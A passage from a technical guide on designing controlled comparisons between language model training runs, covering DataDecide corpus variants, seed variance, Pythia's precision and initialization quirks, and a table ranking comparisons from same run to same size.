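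Many of the 25 corpora are versions of the same corpus with different filters, so the 25 are not independent samples of possible training data. This is an advantage for controlled tests, because two versions may differ in only one respect. Dolma 1.7, for example, comes with and without code. Suppose a direction that tracks indentation appears in all three runs with code and in none of the three without it. If code made no difference, the chance that the three runs with the direction would be exactly the three with code is 1 in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three runs from six.

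Three further corpora mix DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 1.7 in ratios of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. If the choice between these two corpora affects effective rank, the rank should usually change steadily as the ratio changes. An irregular pattern would suggest that the difference comes mainly from the seeds.

Magnusson and colleagues studied whether results from small models can be used to predict which corpus is best for large ones, so they measured benchmark performance rather than activations. They found that the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds can be up to 2 percentage points at 1B. Differences between corpora therefore need to be compared with the variation between seeds, even when the measurement is simple.

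DataDecide can't fully explain a disagreement between Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. None of its corpora is the Pile, and its 1B models stop at 100 billion tokens, a third of Pythia's training. Their peak learning rate is also five times that of OLMo-1B. However, if a pattern is present in Pythia-1B but absent from OLMo-1B and all 75 DataDecide runs at 1B, the choice among these web corpora is unlikely to matter. The architecture, the Pile and the longer training could still explain the difference.

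### Irregularities within Pythia

Comparing different sizes of Pythia controls for corpus and data order, but not for learning rate or depth. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B. Depth does not rise steadily with size, since Pythia-410M has 24 blocks and Pythia-1B has only 16.

EleutherAI trained every Pythia size except 1B in the 16-bit number format fp16. The 1B run had a loss spike late in training that EleutherAI could not fix in fp16, so it trained this model in bf16, which covers a wider range of values with less precision. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) leaves Pythia-1B out of its comparison of sizes, partly for this reason and partly because one of the released checkpoints is defective. OLMo-1B's training also used bf16, so the format makes Pythia-1B more similar to OLMo-1B but less comparable with other Pythia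 models.

The number format used to run the models can also matter. Michaelov and colleagues ran all Pythia models in 32-bit precision because of a known problem with fp16. Using the same format for every model avoids introducing a difference between them during measurement.

The two largest Pythia models, 6.9B and 12B, may have been initialized differently from the smaller ones. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an outside guide to the suite, reports that they were, because their configurations omitted an initialization value. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues* lists an open report in EleutherAI's repository titled "Inconsistent init methods of pythia-6.9b model". Initialization is therefore a possible cause of any pattern that appears only at 6.9B and 12B.

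Other model sizes can help rule out initialization as the cause of a finding. Biderman and colleagues found that, after step 65,000, models with 2.8 billion parameters or more did better on tasks whose terms were frequent in the training data. The two largest models were initialized differently, but the 2.8B model also shows the effect, so initialization can't be the whole explanation.

An architectural control also needs the correct initialization. In the Hugging Face discussion *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, jacobpfau points out that creating a new Pythia model with the Transformers library gives very different starting weights from EleutherAI's scheme. Loading the released step-0 checkpoint avoids this mismatch.

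Finally, some studies may still use the first release of the suite, now called v0. EleutherAI trained its 160M, 410M and 1.4B models with batches of 4 million tokens and later doubled their step labels to match the other sizes. The v0 checkpoint labelled step 1,000 at these three sizes comes from step 500, so it was trained on as many tokens as the other sizes' step 1,000 checkpoints but with half as many updates. In v0, the learning rate decayed to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models and to 10 percent of its peak for the other sizes. The current release, from 2023, corrects both inconsistencies.

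### From the same run to the same size

The comparisons below run from those that hold the most fixed to those that hold the least.

| Comparison | Example | Held fixed | Still varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same run | Two checkpoints of Pythia-1B | Initial weights, architecture, corpus, tokenizer | Amount of training, learning rate |
| Same recipe | Two seeds of Pythia-410M, or of a DataDecide 1B model on one corpus | Architecture, corpus, tokenizer, schedule | Initial weights, data order |
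| Same recipe except corpus | Modern1234 and DCLM1234 | Initial weights, architecture, tokenizer, schedule | Corpus, data order |
| Same corpus | Michaelov and colleagues' transformer and Mamba models with one seed | Corpus, data order, tokenizer | Architecture, initial weights |
| Same tokenizer | Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B | Tokenizer (nearly), depth, width | Corpus, training length, most of the block design |
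| Same size only | Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B | Approximate number of parameters | Nearly everything else |

The order is only a guide, because a new corpus may change some patterns more than a new architecture does, and others less. A researcher can start at the top of the table and move down until the pattern disappears. If the pattern recurs across seeds but disappears when only the corpus changes, the data are the likely cause. If the researcher starts by comparing Pythia-1B with OLMo-1B, a disagreement has too many possible explanations, and the researcher has to go back up the table to the ten runs of Pythia-410M or the three seeds per corpus of DataDecide's 1B models.
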